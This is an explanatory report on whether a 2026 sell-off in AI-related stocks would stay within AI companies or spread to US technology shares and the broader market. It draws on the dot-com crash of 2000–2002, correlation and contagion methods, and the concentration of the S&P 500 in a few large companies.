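# Would an AI stock bust stay within AI companies or pull down US technology shares as a whole?

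## What counts as contained or broad, and how it is measured

Shares in companies that build artificial intelligence or supply the builders rose quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By June 2026 AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. AI shares fell that autumn, and by 1 December they had pushed the index into a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*. If investors lost faith in AI altogether, would the losses stay with AI companies, or would US technology shares fall as a whole?

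A modest loss of confidence in AI can stay largely within AI companies, and did at times in 2026. A deep one would probably pull down most of the technology sector's value, because the companies that pay for AI data centers are also among the largest US technology companies. Some software and service companies might still hold up or even gain. A fall across the whole market would probably need a further cause, such as losses on AI debt, forced selling or a recession.

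### Which shares are technology, and which are AI

For this question it helps to sort technology companies by what their profits depend on.

| Group | What profits mainly depend on | Examples, with official sector |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related stocks | Demand for AI chips, memory, data-center equipment and rented computing, or for the models of listed AI labs | Nvidia and Micron (information technology), Vertiv (industrials) |
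| Large cloud companies | Advertising, shopping, software and cloud services; these companies also pay for most AI data centers | Microsoft (information technology), Alphabet and Meta (communication services), Amazon (consumer discretionary) |
| Other technology stocks | Software, devices, internet and IT services, without a main dependence on AI spending | Apple, Salesforce and Accenture (information technology), Netflix (communication services) |

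The right-hand column shows the trouble with the official labels, which place several large technology companies outside the technology sector. *An Overview of GICS and S&P U.S. Sector & Select Industry Indices* (Wang 2026) explains that the index companies S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI assign every company to one of 11 sectors by its main business, usually the one that brings in most of its revenue. Amazon earns less than a fifth of its revenue from its cloud arm, so it counts as a retailer. Tesla counts as a carmaker, even though its shareholders have hopes for its self-driving cars and robots. In 2018 the index companies moved Alphabet and Facebook, now Meta, into a new communication services sector with telephone companies such as AT&T and Verizon, Randewich reported for Reuters. Stoxray's *Stock Market Sector Classifications* splits Tesla and the rest of the "Magnificent Seven", the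 best-known US technology giants, across three sectors.

Figures for the information technology sector exclude Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, three of the five companies that the Bank of England listed in July as AI "hyperscalers", its term for the biggest builders of AI data centers. Comparisons over time are also harder because Visa and Mastercard were classified as technology companies until 2023 and are now classified as financial ones. MSCI's *Feeling Déjà Vu After 25 Years?* (2025) avoids part of the problem by adding communication services to information technology. By that wider measure, technology made up around 40% of the US market both in 2000 and in early 2025.

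"AI company" is an even looser label. The Bank of England built its basket from the holdings of AI-focused investment funds, and it makes up half of the S&P 500 by value. The official technology sector made up only 38.0% of the index on 30 June (Schwab, 2026), so the Bank's basket must include many companies from outside that sector. JP Morgan's AI basket has only 30 stocks. The list of hyperscalers also changes. By November the Bank had added SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. What it means for a fall to have "stayed within AI" therefore depends on the list used, and on the Bank's list such a fall already covers half the index by value.

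A fall is contained if only AI-related stocks drop at least 20% from a recent high, the usual threshold for a bear market. It is sector-wide if most technology stocks drop that much, and market-wide if most stocks do. A fall that hits AI-related stocks and the large cloud companies but spares everyone else is harder to classify. It is closer to contained when measured by number of companies, but sector-wide when measured by market value, because a few cloud companies are worth more than hundreds of smaller technology firms combined.

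A small example of a contained fall came in July 2026, when the PHLX Semiconductor Index of chip companies dropped 12% in two trading days while the Dow Jones Industrial Average set a record, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*. The Dow covers only 30 large companies, so its record does not prove that most shares rose. Bank of England staff described a broad fall in a scenario they drew up to test the British economy. In it, investors lower the profits they expect from AI and the US stock market falls 45% over six quarters, a figure the staff assumed rather than predicted.

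The word "spillovers" also causes confusion. The Bank of England judged in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that "spillovers across markets have been limited" during the autumn. It meant spillovers from shares into other markets, such as government bonds, so the finding does not cover how far the fall spread from one group of shares to another.

### Whether AI is a bubble

A bubble is a rise that takes prices well above what later profits can justify, followed by a large fall. Because both parts of this definition depend on later events, economists dispute whether anyone can recognize a bubble in advance. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the theory that share prices already reflect what investors know, has long argued that nobody can reliably predict the fall, and that without such a prediction "bubble" is only a label applied in hindsight. Other economists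 reply that some booms show warning signs, such as a rush of companies selling new shares, which indicate that a crash is more likely but not when it will happen.

The argument is hard to settle because share prices depend heavily on future profit growth, which nobody can check today. In the simplest valuation formula, for a company that pays out all its profit, the price equals next year's profit divided by the yearly return investors demand minus the yearly growth rate of profits. If investors demand 8% and expect profits to grow 5% a year for ever, the share is worth about 33 times next year's profit. If they expect 4% growth, it is worth 25 times, a quarter less.

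Of the institutions that think share prices look too high, the Bank of England has made the most detailed case, though it calls prices "stretched". Its measure divides the S&P 500's average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years by its price, then subtracts the inflation-adjusted return on government bonds. The lower the result, the less investors get for taking the risk of owning shares. In June 2026 the measure was falling towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. Past profits are a poor guide for companies that are growing quickly, but the Bank also found the reward low by historical standards when it used analysts' forecasts for three years ahead.

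Those forecasts could prove wrong if suppliers can't deliver enough chips, power and water for the new data centers, customers don't adopt AI at prices that cover its cost, or lenders stop lending. Some of the demand is also circular, because technology companies invest in AI companies that then buy the investors' products. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in November that this circularity makes genuine demand hard to gauge and that AI valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, described the danger as overvalued returns or late profits, according to EconoTimes's *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

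The opposing argument is that profits support the prices, or did after prices fell in the autumn. Companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week of November and then recovered part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). On 23 November Morningstar, an investment research firm, rated two suppliers of the AI boom, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker Applied Materials, as significantly undervalued. Both suppliers are profitable, so their ratings are weak evidence about companies that have yet to show steady profits from AI.

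MSCI made the broader argument in March 2025. It compared the ten stocks that contributed most to US returns in the two years to February 2025 with the ten that contributed most before the 2000 peak. The newer leaders were more profitable relative to the rest of the market, had faster sales growth, and were cheaper relative to the growth that analysts expected. The market had also risen more slowly, by 14.6% a year from 2020 to 2024 compared with 29.7% a year from 1995 to 1999. But the PHLX index rose 97% in the first half of 2026, so MSCI's description of a gradual rally is out of date, at least for chip companies.

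How expensive other shares are matters more to whether a bust would spread than any verdict on AI. When the Bank's staff removed JP Morgan's 30 AI stocks from the S&P 500, the rest of the index still offered investors about the lowest reward since 2007. If only AI shares were expensive, investors who changed their minds about AI would have little reason to mark down an airline or a drugmaker, but if most shares are expensive, a shock that begins with AI could make investors reconsider the others too.

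### Measuring how far a fall has spread

The most direct measure is the fall from the peak, calculated for each group of shares over the same dates. A group that has soared can fall a long way and still be up for the year. For example, a 25% drop from the PHLX index's level in late June would have left it 48% above where it started the year. Shares may also have been falling already for other reasons. Software shares sank early in 2026 because investors feared that new AI models would undercut the companies' business, so part of their fall from the peak reflects AI's success. Measuring each group from its own peak would mix that earlier fall with the later one.

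An analyst can also count companies. The share of technology stocks that have fallen over a month, or that stand more than 20% below their highs, counts Nvidia and a small software firm equally. This kind of detail is not visible in the headline index. *Beneath the Index* (Der Stieg, 2026) shows that the S&P 500 was almost flat in the week to 4 December 2026, losing 0.42 points, while industrial companies gained 3.3%. The three sectors that helped most added about 35 points, so the other eight together must have subtracted roughly as much.

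Comparing the cap-weighted and equal-weighted versions of an index can also help show whether a fall is narrow. Big companies count for more in a cap-weighted index, while every company counts the same in an equal-weighted one. Take an index of seven companies in which one makes up 40% of the value and the others 10% each. If the largest falls 30% and the rest rise 2%, the cap-weighted version drops 10.8% and the equal-weighted version only 2.6%. A gap like that suggests a narrow fall. In October 2026 a fund that tracks the equal-weighted S&P 500 rose over a week in which a fund of chip shares fell. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Equal weight rallies as semis pull back* (2026) treats this as rotation, with investors selling one group of shares to buy another. But interest rates also slipped that week, which can lift smaller and more indebted companies even if no money moves into them from AI shares.

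The most informative measure, and the easiest to get wrong, is beta: how much a stock usually moves when a chosen index or group moves by 1%. To isolate the AI effect, an analyst fits an equation such as

stock's return = a + b₁ × (market's return) + b₂ × (AI basket's return) + the stock's own news

and reads b₂ as the effect of AI after removing the market's own move. Suppose that for some software company b₁ is 1.1 and b₂ is −0.2. It looks like a company that gains when AI shares fall. But if the AI basket makes up half of the market, a 1% fall in AI shares with everything else unchanged lowers the market by 0.5%. The equation then gives 1.1 × (−0.5) + (−0.2) × (−1), or −0.35%. The company falls with AI after all. The remedy is to use a market index that leaves the AI stocks out.

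The same problem may explain why *Stocks Sectors and Success* (2026), from S&P's Indexology Blog, reports that technology had a negative correlation with all ten other sectors. Sectors mostly rise and fall together, so their raw returns rarely show this pattern. It is much more likely in returns measured against the index, where it is partly built in because when the biggest sector beats the average, the others taken together have to lag it.

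### Why a jump in correlation does not prove contagion

Correlation measures how closely two series move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It tends to jump in a crash, but Forbes and Rigobon (1999) showed in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* that it would rise even if the link between the markets had not changed. The jump is therefore not proof of contagion, meaning new links between markets created by panic, though commentators often treat it as such.

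Their argument starts from a simple relation, y = α + βx + ε. Let x be the return on AI shares, y the return on software shares, and ε the software companies' own news. Say β is always 0.5, so software moves half a percent for every 1% move in AI. In calm months AI shares barely move, software's own news dominates, and the correlation is low. In a crash AI shares swing so violently that they drown out the other news. Correlation rises although β is still 0.5. The squared correlation is

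ρ² = β²Var(x) / (β²Var(x) + Var(ε)),

and it grows whenever the variance of x, the usual measure of the size of its swings, grows. Working backwards gives the correlation that the same link would have shown in calm conditions:

ρ* = ρ / √(1 + δ(1 − ρ²)).

Here ρ is the correlation measured in the crisis and δ is the proportional rise in the variance of the market where the trouble began. If the variance triples, δ is 2, and a crisis correlation of 0.8 corrects to 0.8 / √(1 + 2 × 0.36), or about 0.61. If AI and software shares already had a correlation of 0.6 before the crash, the rise to 0.8 is no evidence of a new link. If the earlier correlation was 0.3, the link between them probably did change.

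Forbes and Rigobon tried this on the Hong Kong crash of October 1997, comparing the month after it began with the whole period from January 1996. Raw correlations between Hong Kong and 27 other stock markets averaged 0.53 in the crisis month, and a standard test found contagion in 15 of them. After correction, the average was 0.32 and only Italy still showed contagion. The result is less decisive than it sounds, because one month holds few observations and the corrected estimates are therefore very imprecise. France's corrected correlation rose from 0.25 in the stable period to 0.60 in the crisis, yet the test found no contagion there. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia applied a more general test to the same crash and found contagion in 5 of 17 countries.

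Contagion is also narrower than spread, because it covers only the losses beyond what the ordinary link between shares in calm times would produce. Software shares with a beta of 0.5 to AI shares would fall about 20% if AI shares fell 40%, without any contagion. That ordinary link accounts for much of how far an AI bust might reach.

The correction also assumes that trouble runs one way, from x to y, and that no outside shock hits both. These assumptions are a weakness for AI shares, because AI and software shares both react to interest rates, and chipmakers and cloud companies affect each other through cloud companies' spending, which is chipmakers' revenue. Forbes and Rigobon thought such complications made little difference to their results. In a later review, *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, Rigobon was more cautious, concluding that feedback and missing variables, combined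 with changing volatility, produce biases that shift over time. The corrected figure is therefore most useful for ruling out false alarms about AI shares. If it drops back to the calm-time level, the raw jump is not evidence of a new link. If it stays well above that level, an analyst still has to rule out a shared cause, such as higher interest rates, before blaming AI.

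## How the dot-com crash spread between 2000 and 2002

The dot-com crash, a collapse in internet and other technology shares, began in March 2000. For about a year the losses were mostly among technology and telephone companies, while many other shares rose. By the end of 2002 almost every part of the market had fallen. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78%, from 5,048 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114 on 9 October 2002, according to Kiplinger's *3 Lessons for Investors From the Tech Bubble* (2015).

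The table gives yearly returns in percent. They include dividends, except for the Nasdaq, whose dividends were tiny. The figures for the S&P 500 and its sectors come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, and those for value and growth shares come from the consultancy Callan (2009). Value shares have low prices relative to a company's profits or assets, while the prices of growth shares depend more on expected growth.

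| Group | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −39 | −21 | −32 | −67 |
| S&P 500 | −9 | −12 | −22 | −38 |
| Large growth shares | −22 | −13 | −24 | −48 |
| Large value shares | +6 | −12 | −21 | −26 |
| Small value shares | +23 | +14 | −11 | +24 |
| Information technology | −41 | −26 | −37 | −73 |
| Telecommunications | −39 | −12 | −34 | −65 |
| Consumer discretionary | −20 | +3 | −24 | −37 |
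| Industrials | +6 | −6 | −26 | −26 |
| Utilities | +57 | −30 | −30 | −23 |
| Materials | −16 | +3 | −5 | −18 |
| Energy | +16 | −10 | −11 | −8 |
| Financials | +26 | −9 | −15 | −2 |
| Health care | +37 | −12 | −19 | −2 |
| Consumer staples | +17 | −6 | −4 | +5 |

### From a technology fall to a general one

The Nasdaq lost 37.3% between 10 March and 23 May 2000, then rose by a quarter from that low by the end of June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Longtime Wallflowers Keep New Star Status?*. The S&P 500 fell much less, dropping about 11% at its worst that spring, and on 1 September it was less than half a percent below its March record, based on the dates in Marotta On Money's *The Dot Com Bubble*, an investment adviser's history of the crash.

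Both indices fell over the following six months, and the S&P 500 entered a bear market on 12 March 2001, almost a year after its peak. The fall was narrower than this suggests, because the index is weighted by market value and many of its biggest companies were technology companies. The equal-weighted S&P 500, which gives every company the same weight, beat the ordinary version by 29.2 percentage points in the year to February 2001, according to Indexology Blog's *Unusual but not unprecedented* (2020). With dividends included, the equal-weighted index reached a record high on 22 May 2001, ten weeks after the ordinary index entered a bear market, and only then began its long fall, according to PortfoliosLab's *S&P 500 Equal Weighted TR Index*.

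From then until October 2002, stocks fell across the market, and the equal-weighted index lost 39%. In 2002 all ten S&P sectors lost money and the New York Stock Exchange's index had its worst year since 1974, according to the Boston Fed's *Stock Market Report* (2003). The Nasdaq, the S&P 500 and the Dow all hit their lowest point in years on 9 October, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Financial Markets Rocked Again In '02* (2002). If the threshold is a 20% fall, the crash was sector-wide by early 2001 and market-wide by the autumn of 2002.

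### Inside technology

Internet shares fell first. The number of internet funds had grown from four at the start of 1999 to about 35 by the spring of 2000. A Morningstar analyst estimated in The Christian Science Monitor's *Internet funds* (2000) that many buyers of these funds lost half their money in two months. Telecom shares also weakened early. By the end of June 2000, the average communications fund had lost 3.9% since January, while the average technology fund was up 5.3%. The telecom and technology industries were closely tied because telephone companies bought much of what network-equipment makers sold, sometimes with loans from those makers.

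The order in which chip, network-equipment and software companies fell is harder to establish, because they all dropped in the spring of 2000, partly recovered over the summer and fell again from the autumn. Cisco, the leading maker of network equipment, peaked on 27 March 2000, little more than two weeks after the Nasdaq. Microsoft also faced a government plan to break it up that spring. The differences between these groups had mostly disappeared within a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech Fund Losses Go From Bad to Worse* reported that by early March 2001 most technology funds had lost more than half their value in twelve months, and nearly half of the funds had lost more than 60%.

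Very few technology funds escaped the crash, and those that did well had mostly moved away from owning technology shares. Morningstar surveyed 200 technology funds at the end of 2000 and found four with a gain, according to eWeek's *Putting It In Perspective* (2001). One of the four made its money by betting that internet shares would fall. Another, PIMCO Global Innovation, had sold its phone, fiber-optic and chip shares and bought drug and health-care companies. In 2001 four of 366 technology funds gained, and the average fund lost 38%. The best performer that year was an internet fund whose top holdings included a British life insurer and a manufacturer of plastic films, according to La Monica's *Top of the tech heap* (2002).

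These surveys probably make technology look more uniform than it was. Most funds held the same few dozen large companies, so a small software firm that prospered in 2001 would hardly show up in them. But large technology companies with real profits also fell. Cisco had about $2.7 billion in profit on $18.9 billion of sales, and its price at the peak was 148 times its yearly profit per share. By 12 March 2001 the shares had lost 76.5%. Cisco's shares had been so expensive that healthy profits gave them little protection, which weakens the case for AI shares based on the leading companies' profits. The parallel is imperfect, though, because today's leaders were much cheaper relative to expected growth when MSCI compared the two booms in 2025.

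### Outside technology

Six of the ten S&P sectors rose in 2000, led by utilities, health care and financial companies. By mid-December the average health-care fund had gained 46% for the year, real-estate funds 23% and natural-resources funds 18%, while funds of large growth shares had lost 13%, according to CNN/Money (2000). Few of these gains had begun before the crash. At the end of March only two sectors outside technology were up for the year, according to Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who called what followed "a huge rotation back into the old economy" (quoted in Ritholtz, 2021).

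Some contemporaries saw the same thing happening. In mid-2000 a J.P. Morgan strategist told the Los Angeles Times that events had forced many fund managers to start buying shares they didn't own, as a hedge. But soaring oil and gas prices also lifted energy companies, and a biotechnology boom accounted for much of the gain in health-care funds. Those sectors would probably have done well in 2000 even if no money had left technology.

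The neglected shares also started from a low point. The Indexology Blog (2023) showed that the equal-weighted S&P 500 lagged the ordinary index by 10.79 percentage points in the six months to February 2000, its worst such stretch on record. It led by 20.04 points in the six months to February 2001, its best. Investors who sold technology shares could move into cheaper ones without leaving the stock market. That option looked weaker in 2026, since the Bank of England's staff found the S&P 500 expensive even without its AI stocks.

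Small value shares kept rising in 2001, gaining 14%, while large value shares lost 12%. Only two sectors, materials and consumer discretionary, rose that year, each by 4% or less. In 2002 even shares usually considered safe lost money, and only some narrow industries gained. Of the 86 listed by the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2002), 22 rose, including casinos, by 12.5%, and home builders, by 1%.

The pattern was similar when shares were grouped by type of company instead of industry. Real Investment Advice's *The Low Beta Boom* sorted US shares into tenths by beta, using data from the economist Kenneth French. The tenth with the highest beta rose 111% in the boom of 1998 to 2000 but earned 2% over the full period from 1998 to 2003. The tenth with the lowest beta barely moved in the boom and earned 35% over the full period. The least profitable companies also led during the boom but lost 21% from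 1998 to 2003.

The number of sectors that escaped the crash depends on the starting date. From the S&P 500's peak on 24 March 2000 to its low on 9 October 2002, seven of the ten sectors fell by more than 20%, according to Fortune Financial Advisors' *Comparing Sector Performance During the Last Two Bear Markets*. Energy lost 18%, health care lost 7%, and consumer staples (companies that make or sell everyday goods such as food) gained 24%. From the start of 2000 to the end of 2002, staples gained only 5%, because part of their later gain was a recovery from a slump in early 2000, when technology shares were still rising sharply.

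### Whether the bubble extended beyond technology

One possible reason why other shares eventually fell is that they too had become overpriced. Anderson, Brooks and Katsaris (2010), in *Speculative Bubbles in the S&P 500*, tested this on monthly data for the index and ten sectors from January 1973 to June 2004. They first estimated what each sector was worth from its dividends. In the basic version a sector's fair value is its current dividend multiplied by its average price-to-dividend ratio over the whole period. The bubble is the part of the price above that value, as a share of the price:

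B = 1 − (average price-to-dividend ratio × dividend) / price.

If a sector usually trades at 30 times its dividends and now trades at 75 times, B is 1 − 30/75, or 60%. For six sectors, including IT, they used a more elaborate method that allows for predictable changes in dividend growth.

They then assumed that in any month a bubble either survives or starts to collapse, and that different equations govern returns in the two cases:

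if it survives: return = a₁ + b₁B + c₁V + news

if it collapses: return = a₂ + b₂B + news

chance that it survives = Φ(a₃ + b₃|B| + c₃V)

V measures unusually heavy trading, which investors may take as a sign that others are selling. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the theory is right, a larger bubble should make a collapse more likely and cause larger losses when it happens, so b₂ and b₃ should be negative. Returns while the bubble survives should be higher, to pay investors for the risk.

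The estimates for the S&P 500 fit this pattern. With normal trading volume, the chance that a bubble survives the next month is Φ(1.06 − 1.72B), where B is the bubble's share of the index's price. A market with no bubble has a 14% chance of being in the collapsing state the next month. In January 2000 the estimated bubble was 60% of the index's price, which raises that chance to about 49%. At that size, the average monthly return would be a gain of about 3% if the bubble survived and a loss of about 3% if it did not.

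Evidence of a bubble was clearest in IT, financials, general industrials and non-cyclical services, and weaker in cyclical services, basic industries and utilities. The paper counts all seven, out of ten sectors, and concludes that the bubble of the 1990s was "surprisingly pervasive". That count is generous, because a simpler model, with no bubble that swells and bursts, explained returns better for utilities, and the full bubble model beat all its rivals in only four sectors.

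The larger doubt concerns the use of dividends. More than half of the companies in the IT sector paid none, so a dividend-based value for IT is close to guesswork. At the March 2000 peak the measure put the IT bubble at 91% of the price, so the shares cost about eleven times their estimated value. Anderson and colleagues accept the problem but argue that it cannot explain the results for banks and industrial firms, where dividends are a better guide. They also found that prices looked high relative to profits in most sectors. But many established companies shifted from dividends to buying back their own shares in the 1980s and 1990s, which lowers dividends relative to price even when nothing is overpriced. That would look like a growing bubble in the sectors the argument relies on. The model also gave poor warning of the crash, because it indicated a high risk of collapse in IT for five years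 before the collapse came.

Another version of the paper's model tests whether a bubble in one sector affected the others. It lets each sector's returns and chance of collapse depend on last month's bubble and trading volume in all ten sectors. The size of the IT bubble helped to predict returns or the chance of collapse in seven of the nine other sectors. Non-cyclical consumer goods and utilities seemed fairly isolated. But basic industries, cyclical consumer goods and resources also appeared to influence many other sectors, so the paper concludes that the influence ran in several directions, not only from technology.

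This is weaker evidence of spread from technology than it first seems. The IT bubble could affect each sector through returns in either state or through the chance of collapse. With three tests per sector at the 5% significance level, luck alone would produce an apparent effect in one or two of the nine sectors. Seven is well above that, provided the estimates are reliable. They may not be, because the model has 55 parameters for each sector and only 378 months of data. A much simpler version, in which each sector responds only to its own bubble and the market's, did nearly as well. The full version beat it in only four of the ten sectors: basic industries, cyclical consumer goods, financials and resources. In the other six, knowing which part of the market had the bubble added little. A shared cause, such as falling interest rates or general optimism, would produce that result as easily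 as spread from technology. However, IT was so large a part of the index by 2000 that the market bubble was partly an IT bubble. The estimates average over three decades, including the 1987 crash, so they do not isolate what happened after March 2000.

The dates also don't settle which sector led the decline. Basic industries turned down in May 1999, almost a year before the Nasdaq, which the paper takes as a sign that the collapse began in conventional sectors. The more obvious explanation is that investors were selling those shares to buy technology. The paper also dates the downturn in IT to March 2000 in one place and September 2000 in another, perhaps because either the spring or the autumn drop could be taken as the turning point on a chart.

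Its evidence of a move to safer sectors is easier to check. The four sectors with the smallest bubbles in March 2000 (non-cyclical consumer goods, financials, resources and utilities) had larger ones by the end of the sample. Utilities, financials and basic industries together grew from about 25% of the S&P 500 in January 2000 to over 30% a year later. Part of that increase would have happened without any gains in those sectors. If their value had stayed flat while the whole index lost 10%, their share would have risen from 25% to about 28%. The rest reflects real gains, which fit the returns in the table. They show that investors came to prefer these shares, but not that money moved into them from technology, since someone had to buy every technology share that was sold.

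### Other causes of the general fall

The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000 to cool the economy. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, so they hurt growth shares most, and they probably helped to start the fall in technology shares. They cannot explain the broader market's fall, because the Fed cut rates throughout 2001 and its main rate was below 2% in 2002, when every sector fell.

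The US recession of March to November 2001 fits the timing better, since the equal-weighted index turned down two months after it began. But the index kept falling for almost a year after the recession ended, and the recession was partly caused by the bust, because companies had slashed their spending on computers and networks.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 hurt the market only briefly. The S&P 500 fell 8.17% that month, but the monthly returns listed by StatMuse imply that it had regained the whole loss by the end of November. The index had already dropped about 14% in 2001 by the end of August, slightly more than its 13% loss for the full year, so the attacks did not add to the year's loss, although the market might have recovered sooner without them.

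The accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom are better candidates to explain the last stage of the crash. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, and WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 to hiding billions of dollars in costs. The frauds gave investors a reason to distrust the reported profits of all companies, even those with no link to technology. The number of New York-listed shares at their lowest price in a year jumped in July 2002, just after WorldCom's admission, and again in October. Enron's collapse also damaged other power traders, which helps explain why utilities, a refuge for investors in 2000, lost 30% in each of the next two years. But WorldCom had grown huge in the telecom boom, and the costs it hid became hard to bear once the boom ended.

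The recession and the frauds are the most plausible reasons why the fall in technology shares spread to the wider market, and the bust contributed to both. These studies do not separate the bust's effect on other shares from the effects of the recession and the frauds. The fall in technology shares does not seem to have been enough by itself, since most other shares rose during its first year.

### Survival and recovery

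The parts of the market that fell last were also the first to recover. The equal-weighted S&P 500, counting dividends, was back at its old peak by December 2003. The ordinary S&P 500, without dividends, took until 30 May 2007. The Nasdaq was still 7% short of its 2000 record in January 2015.

Individual technology companies did worse than the Nasdaq's slow recovery implies. Of the technology firms that lost half their value between 2000 and 2003, fewer than 20% ever passed their earlier highs, and those that did took seven years on average, according to MSCI's *Seven Lean Years and Other Lessons from the Last Tech-Stock Correction* (2022). Most of the rest went bankrupt, dropped out of the indices or were bought within a decade. An index hides much of this because it replaces failing or shrinking companies with growing ones.

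The firms that recovered tended to be larger, less risky and financially stronger. MSCI measured those traits in 2003, after the crash had already separated strong firms from weak ones, so they would have been less useful to an investor choosing among technology shares in early 2000. Large size at the peak did not guarantee recovery. The Canadian equipment maker Nortel, once worth $283 billion, went bankrupt. Its American rival Lucent, once worth $285 billion, ended up as part of a French company worth $10 billion.

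In 1999, 173 funds at least doubled their investors' money. Kiplinger's *The Rocky Road for the Stars of '99* found that six years later, about a quarter of them had closed or merged into other funds, and only 25 of the survivors had made money over the period.

Even the companies that survived the crash in good health did not soon regain their peak market values. In January 2015, Microsoft was worth $389 billion, down from $642 billion at its dot-com peak, and Cisco was worth $142 billion, down from $557 billion.

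## How the size of AI companies pulls down the indices

In the dot-com crash, the S&P 500 entered a bear market before its equal-weighted version had peaked, because so many of the S&P 500's biggest members were technology companies. Technology companies now make up an even larger share of the index, so a bust confined to them could make the S&P 500 fall as if there were a market-wide crash.

### How an index falls while most of its members hold up

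The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, counting only the shares that the public can buy. To see what one group does to the index, split the index in two:

index return = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Here w is the falling group's share of the index at the start, a is the group's return, and b is the return of all the other companies together.

The market newsletter Der Stieg put technology's weight in the index at 36.71% in mid-November 2026. If technology shares fell 40% and all other shares stayed flat, the index would fall 14.7% (0.367 × 40%), which is a correction even though most of its members would not have moved. The other shares would have to rise 23.2% (14.7 / 0.633) to cancel the loss. If they instead fell about 8.4%, the index would be down 20% and in a bear market.

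Estimates of technology's weight differ by a few points. EconoTimes' *CNA Says S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Fell 6.8% in October* (2026) reports a figure of 38.40% for 29 October from the asset manager State Street, while Schwab's *Sector Views* (2026) gave 39.7% in the autumn. Der Stieg's sector labels differ slightly from the official ones, and the weight moves with prices. These differences matter little here, because each extra point of weight adds only 0.4 points to the index's loss if technology shares fall 40%.

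The choice of group matters much more. The table shows what a 40% fall would do to the S&P 500 if all other shares stayed flat.

| Group that falls 40% | Share of the S&P 500 | Effect on the index | Rise in the rest that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron | 9.8% (end of November) | −3.9% | 4.4% |
| Technology sector | 36.7% (mid-November) | −14.7% | 23.2% |
| Technology and communication services | 49.6% (autumn) | −19.8% | 39.4% |
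| Bank of England's AI basket | about 50% (June) | about −20% | about 40% |

A collapse in the four chipmakers' shares alone would barely move the index, but a 40% fall in the Bank of England's basket would by itself bring it close to a bear market.

In October 2026 the technology sector fell 6.8%, but nine of the 11 sectors and more than 70% of the companies in the S&P 500 rose, and the index lost less than 1%. Technology took about 2.6 points off the index, so the other companies together must have gained more than 2.6%. Over the four weeks to 30 October the equal-weighted index rose 4.4% while the ordinary one fell 1.1%. Technology's direct effect on the index explains only part of the November losses. In the week to 20 November, for example, technology accounted for about 4.5 points of the index's 8.6% loss, and falls in every other sector made up the rest.

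The same arithmetic had lifted the S&P 500 strongly in May 2026. S&P's technology index returned 19.8% that month, while the S&P 500 without technology lost 0.51%, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dashboard* (2026).

As a group of stocks falls, its weight in the index also shrinks, so further falls pull the index down less. If technology shares fell 40% and everything else stayed flat, the index would lose 14.7% and technology's weight would drop from 36.7% to 25.8%. A second 40% fall would then take 10.3% off the index. Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 shrank this way in November, from about 7.1% to about 5.1% in two weeks, judging by the points its moves took off the index.

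Indices that give less weight to giant companies would fall less. On 29 May technology made up 40.6% of the S&P 500 but only 15.7% of S&P's index of medium-sized companies and 15.8% of its index of small ones. A 40% fall in technology shares would take about 6% off either of the latter two indices. The effect on the equal-weighted S&P 500 would be similar, because only about one in seven of its companies is in technology.

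### The same effect inside a technology index

A technology index is even more concentrated in its largest companies. According to Schwab's autumn figures, the three largest made up 56.6% of the S&P 500's technology sector, and the ten largest made up 76.6%. Apple, one of the three, does not depend mainly on AI spending, so its shares could limit the sector's fall in an AI bust.

Der Stieg lists how far the leading shares moved in the week to 4 December and how many points each added to or took off the S&P 500. These figures imply that at the start of that week Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron together made up about 28% of the technology sector, Apple 24% and Microsoft 17%.

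If the four chipmakers fell 40% and all other technology shares stayed flat, the sector would lose about 11%. The others would need to rise 15.5% to offset that loss. If Microsoft, a large buyer of AI chips, fell 40% too, the sector would lose about 18%. These figures leave out losses at smaller AI-related companies, such as makers of chipmaking equipment, so they are too low.

A technology index could therefore come close to a bear market while most software, device and IT-service companies held their value. So a headline about a technology bear market is weak evidence that most technology companies' shares have fallen.

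### Concentration now and in March 2000

Technology and communications companies made up about 40% of the US market in both March 2000 and March 2025, and their share has grown since. In late 2025, Yardeni QuickTakes' *MARKET CALL* put the two sectors at a record 45.2% of the S&P 500, and Schwab's autumn 2026 figures add up to 49.6%. The comparison with 2000 is rough because the communications sector included only telephone companies at the time.

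In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the information technology sector alone at 35% of the S&P 500, about the same as in the dot-com bubble, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns*. By June 2026 the sector's share was "well above dotcom bubble-era levels", according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance presents new risks* (2026). The autumn sell-off brought it back to about 35% by early December, by Der Stieg's count.

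The ten largest companies made up a record 43% of the S&P 500 in July 2026 (Greenberg, 2026, *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*), up from a little over a quarter in March 2000. The exact figure depends on details such as whether Alphabet's two classes of shares count as one company, but no reasonable count would close the gap. The ten largest in 2000 also included General Electric, Exxon Mobil and Walmart, none of which depended on the internet. In October 2025, just seven companies, all of them technology companies in the everyday sense, made up 33% of the index.

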